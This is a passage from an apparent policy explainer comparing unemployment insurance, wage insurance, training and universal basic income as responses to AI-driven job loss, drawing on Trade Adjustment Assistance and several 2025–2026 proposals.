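The bigger problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was that it reached too few workers. The Department of Labor counts more than 2.5 million workers helped since 1974, while *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), from the steelworkers' union (USW), puts the number served at more than 5 million. The union may be counting everyone whose layoff the government certified, and the department only those who used the program. If so, about half of the eligible workers took part. Many others probably lost jobs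 to imports without anyone filing a petition for them.

Even participants used only some of the benefits. In fiscal year 2021, 95 percent of them received job-search help or other employment services, 51 percent received training and 11 percent received wage insurance. Fewer than 1 percent used the allowances for moving or for looking for work in other areas.

The program also depended on political support for trade deals. Congress usually renewed it together with laws that expanded trade, because the program helped those laws win votes. After trade deals lost support in both parties, the program became harder to renew. In July 2021 service workers lost the right to file new petitions, and a year later the department stopped certifying anyone. The House passed two bills that would have extended the program through fiscal year 2028, but neither extension became law. People already receiving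 benefits could keep them, and the program had 6,886 participants in fiscal year 2023. The second Trump administration has proposed ending what remains.

A program for workers who lose jobs to AI would need to be far larger than Trade Adjustment Assistance, which approved nearly 700,000 workers in 1980, its busiest year. In Levy Yeyati's fast path, AI displaces more than twenty times as many workers in the peak year.

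### Why single out AI at all?

There are reasonable arguments for a special program. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs to compensate those who lost, leaving nobody worse off. The same could be true of AI if it makes some companies much richer by replacing their own or other companies' workers.

People who lose their jobs to technology may also need more help than other unemployed people. Dynan and colleagues cite Mei and Rindels (2026), who estimate that these workers' earnings fall further over the long term. A program limited to them could afford to pay each person more.

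Another argument for a separate program is funding. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that automation could reduce the number of people paying into social insurance programs just as more people need them. A tax on AI companies could cover the shortfall. But the government could spend that money on anyone who loses a job, so this supports a new tax more than a separate program.

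Limiting aid to people who lose jobs to AI would also treat similar people differently. If two accountants lose their jobs in the same month, one because her employer bought AI software and the other because his went bankrupt, only the first would qualify. Yet both are looking for work in an occupation with fewer openings and may have to retrain or accept lower pay.

### Could anyone certify that AI took a job?

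Job losses from AI leave less evidence for an investigator to check than job losses from trade, which often leave import records or a factory that has moved to Mexico. A company that uses no AI might even cut staff because it has lost customers to a competitor that does. One TAA petition could cover everyone at a closed factory, but AI might remove two jobs in each of a thousand offices, which would require a thousand investigations.

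Dynan and colleagues think any program tied to a single cause of job loss is weakened by the need to certify that cause for each worker. Unemployment insurance avoids this problem, since a laid-off worker does not have to show that AI was responsible.

The government could ask employers to state why they cut jobs. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Anthropic also wants AI developers and other firms, including itself, to report how they use AI and how it affects their workers. It recommends focusing on what can be observed directly, such as how intensively workers use AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes the bills before Congress as first steps and also calls for better measurement.

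These reports would be useful for statistics, but risky to use for deciding who gets benefits. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth notes that employers already blame AI for layoffs whether or not the evidence supports them. A sympathetic manager would have good reason to name AI as the cause if that brought workers extra benefits at no cost to the company, but few companies would name it if that raised their taxes. Layoff reports would also miss graduates who were never hired.

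### Tests that don't require a cause

A compromise is to look for signs that a job loss will last, without asking what caused it. Dynan and colleagues suggest three: a mass layoff, falling employment in the worker's occupation, or a large drop in pay after the worker finds a new job.

Limiting aid to people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs would be the easiest rule to check, but it would leave out people who worked for small firms. Someone who loses a job at a ten-person translation agency may have as much trouble finding work as someone laid off by a large company.

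The Century Foundation has proposed extending TAA to all permanently displaced workers, including those who lose jobs because of technology or a major change in government policy. To certify that automation caused a job loss, officials would use a list of affected occupations instead of investigating each layoff. Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021) also proposed widening TAA to cover job losses from AI and robotics.

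Basing eligibility on a list of occupations would lead to mistakes. A bookkeeper whose employer went bankrupt would qualify, while a warehouse planner replaced by software might not, if warehouse planning wasn't on the list. The first mistake matters little, because the bookkeeper would be looking for work in a shrinking occupation. The second is more serious and would be common in the early years, before employment data showed which occupations AI was affecting.

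A drop in pay is the most direct sign of a lasting loss, but it appears only after the worker has found a new job. Governments can therefore use it to decide who gets wage insurance, but not who gets longer unemployment benefits.

### Unemployment insurance, wage insurance or training

Dynan and colleagues compare three ways to help people who lose jobs to AI.

| | Who gets help | Form of aid | Main advantage | Main weakness |
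|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader UI | People who lose a job for any reason | Weekly cash while they are out of work | It already exists in every state | It stops when they take a job, even at much lower pay |
| Wage insurance | People whose new job pays less | Part of the difference in pay, for a limited time | It rewards taking a job | It gives nothing to people who can't find one |
| Training and job-search help | Anyone the program accepts | Courses, advice and sometimes an allowance | Good programs raise earnings for years | Quality varies widely |

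Broader UI would reach the most people soonest. Its main drawback for workers changing occupation is that longer benefits can make looking for a job or retraining less urgent. One remedy is to pay the extra weeks only to people taking steps toward new work, as TAA did by requiring most people to enroll in training. But a training requirement can also push people into courses they don't need just to keep their income, and Leibenluft argues that workers should have more say in how they adjust.

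As a share of GDP, US public spending on training and employment services is less than a fifth of the average among advanced economies. Doubts about whether the programs work may be one reason. Federal training has a mixed record, but Dynan and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Katz and colleagues that found large and lasting gains from programs that train people for particular industries. These programs screen applicants, teach both technical and social skills, and help with problems outside the classroom. They focus on industries where local employers are hiring, so they would help less if AI reduced hiring in many industries at once. Screening may also exclude the people who would find it hardest to retrain.

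### Half the gap for two years

TAA's wage insurance used a simple formula:

weekly payment = ½ × (old weekly pay − new weekly pay)

Payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total. The table applies the formula to three workers.

| Worker | Old weekly pay | New weekly pay | Weekly payment | New pay plus payment | When the $10,000 runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $800 | $640 | $80 | $720 | Not within two years |
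| Office administrator | $1,000 | $700 | $150 | $850 | After 67 weeks |
| Financial analyst | $2,500 | $1,250 | $625 | $1,875 | After 16 weeks |

(The real program would have paid the analyst nothing, because it excluded people whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year.)

Wage insurance makes a lower-paying job more attractive. If the administrator gets $500 a week in UI, taking the $700 job raises their income by $200, or by $350 with wage insurance. The analyst in the earlier example was getting $1,100 a week with the $600 supplement. Taking a job at half the old salary would raise the analyst's weekly income by $150 without wage insurance and by $775 with it.

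The best American evidence comes from a 2024 study of Trade Adjustment Assistance by Hyman, Kovak and Leive. They used the program's age limit to compare workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with slightly younger ones. According to Dynan and colleagues, the study found that eligibility substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. Anthropic interprets this evidence as showing that wage insurance paid for itself, because the government spent less on unemployment insurance and collected more income tax, but adds that studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

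The payment might lead people to settle for a poor job. If the administrator turned down the $700 job to wait for one at $800, the gain would be only $50 a week, because the payment would fall by $50. Earlier research by Hyman and colleagues suggests this is not a large problem, since eligible workers earned about as much in the long run as similar workers who were not eligible.

These results may not carry over to a fast automation shock. The workers were around 50 years old and had lost their jobs to trade while employers elsewhere were still hiring. If few employers are hiring, a reward for taking a job has less effect. Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates looking for a first job, because they have no previous wage to compare with the new one.

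The cost of wage insurance is easier to limit than that of unemployment insurance (UI). With a cap of $10,000 per worker, covering 2 million displaced workers would cost at most $20 billion over two years, even if all of them found lower-paying jobs and used the full amount. Paying the same people $600 a week would cost $62 billion for one year, though they would receive that money while they had no wages.

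Some people may consider wage insurance unfair, because two people doing the same job for the same pay would have different incomes if one of them used to earn more. Dynan and colleagues suggest funding it through a tax on employed workers, so that people pay in while they have a job and draw on it if their pay falls. Congress could also raise taxes on everyone or only on people with high incomes.

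### Plans from 2026

*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, proposes helping people who lose a job for any reason. It calls for larger and longer UI benefits and for broader eligibility under more uniform rules. These changes would in effect make permanent some of what Congress did temporarily with the supplement, the extra weeks and PUA. The institute also warns that eligibility for a separate AI program would be hard to define and that the program could lapse if Congress did not renew it. TAA had both problems. General eligibility is the plan's main strength, but UI alone would not help with the lower pay that many displaced workers would face in their next job.

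Third Way, a center-left think tank, puts education and training first in its plan, then calls for a major upgrade of UI.

Anthropic links the form of aid to the unemployment rate but gives no dollar amounts or overall cost. The company develops AI, so it has an interest in how governments tax and regulate the technology.

| Unemployment | Who would qualify | Main income support |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Displaced workers who take lower-paying jobs | Temporary, capped wage insurance |
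| About 10 percent | Unemployed people, including those who have used up UI and new entrants who cannot find work | Longer UI and monthly payments for basic needs |
| Above historical peaks | Also underemployed people and those who never qualified for UI | Longer benefits that move toward the same amount for everyone, and more generous wage insurance |

Most of this aid would not require proof that AI caused a job loss. The exception is extra help for workers in industries where AI is causing severe job losses. It would start at about 10 percent unemployment and could include retraining and longer income support. People receiving the monthly payments would get more if they took jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care, teaching or elder care.

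The monthly payments would fill the same gap as PUA and also cover people who have used up their regular benefits. Moving everyone toward the same benefit would resemble the flat pandemic supplement, but the reasons would be fairness and cost, whereas the supplement was flat because of old computer systems. Anthropic argues that paying a former analyst more than a former clerk becomes harder to justify if people stay unemployed for years.

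For the most severe case, Anthropic lists possible sources of money, including higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and a levy on AI use, but endorses none of them. Anthropic also proposes tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles, while acknowledging that pandemic aid to employers attracted fraud. Like job-retention schemes, the credits would help people who already have jobs.

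*Resilient by Design*, a 2025 proposal by the economist Ioana Marinescu, has a similar structure but ties the first stage to AI. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If AI caused large and lasting unemployment, the focus would move from insurance to an income guarantee. Each stage's aid suits its problem, but the first stage would need a way to decide whom AI had displaced. A list of occupations or a test for lower pay would be more practical than investigating individual layoffs.

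The same choice matters for Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which proposes "transition insurance" against disruption caused by AI. Insurance against a long job search or a fall in pay could use wage and benefit records that states already have. If a policy covered only losses caused by AI, someone would have to decide whether AI caused each loss, and some workers would use up their savings while they waited.

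Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify delay. Leibenluft's earlier work for the same organization called for aid that matches the scale of job losses and avoids complex approvals that keep people waiting. The pandemic supports avoiding such approvals, since stimulus checks, which required no judgment about anyone's job, arrived weeks before many unemployment benefits. Leibenluft still expects displaced workers to need some special help. He also favors better training and more investment in places that lose many jobs. These measures could go to everyone in a shrinking occupation or area without requiring proof that AI caused the losses.

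### Paying everyone

A *universal basic income* is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It would reach freelancers and graduates as well as laid-off employees, and no one would have to determine whether AI caused a job loss. Anthropic lists it only as a possible response if unemployment rises above historical peaks.

The stimulus checks are the closest pandemic example, but they were one-time payments and excluded people with high incomes. Paying $1,000 a month to the 228 million adults who were eligible for the first check would cost about $2.7 trillion a year, or more than 8 percent of GDP. If 10 million of them had lost their jobs to AI, only about 4 cents of each dollar would go to displaced workers.

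A universal payment would also give each displaced worker fairly little. The office administrator who earned $1,000 a week would get about $230 a week, less than half of their regular UI. A universal payment could supplement UI but would be a poor replacement for it.

The case for paying everyone is stronger if most people can no longer expect to find work. Insurance replaces part of a wage for a limited time, which makes little sense if there are few jobs to return to. But even then, Americans may prefer work to cash. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. In response, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job, 31 percent chose a universal monthly payment, and 24 percent were unsure.

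### The fraud objection

Critics on the right argue that the government should not expand the safety net in response to AI. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, contend that such programs have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. That concern applies most to benefits that last for years and stop when someone takes a job, and much less to wage insurance, which people can get only by working.

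*Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute op-ed in the New York Post, focuses on fraud and mainly criticizes Senator Wyden's proposal for a permanent version of PUA. It cites an Illinois audit that found identity thieves had taken half of the state's PUA payments, and a Colorado report that 75 percent of claims were fraudulent. New Jersey's labor commissioner, who had run the program there, told lawmakers in 2023, "Don't ever pass a program like PUA again."

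Evermore blames the losses on the conditions in which states had to run the program. International crime rings had found the new benefits by May 2020, when states were focused on getting money out and were using computer systems that governments had neglected for decades. She proposes bringing excluded workers into a reformed UI system before the next crisis. She also opposes adding another separate program on top of UI, so both sides agree that Congress should not improvise a second PUA.

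The fraud record is a strong argument against paying people who only declare themselves eligible, but a weaker one against the other plans. Longer UI would go mostly to people whose past jobs the state has already checked. Wage insurance would require records of both the old and new jobs, although an employer and worker could still cheat by reporting a low wage and paying the rest in cash.

The op-ed instead proposes merging 70 small and medium-sized safety-net programs, which together receive over $115 billion a year, into a single grant to each state. States would decide who qualified and could spend the money on retraining, moving costs or other needs, which would give them more freedom to respond to local job losses. But total funding would be capped and would not grow as more people lost work. Paying 2 million displaced workers $600 a week for a year would take more than half of the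 money, leaving much less for the low-income people who depend on those programs now.
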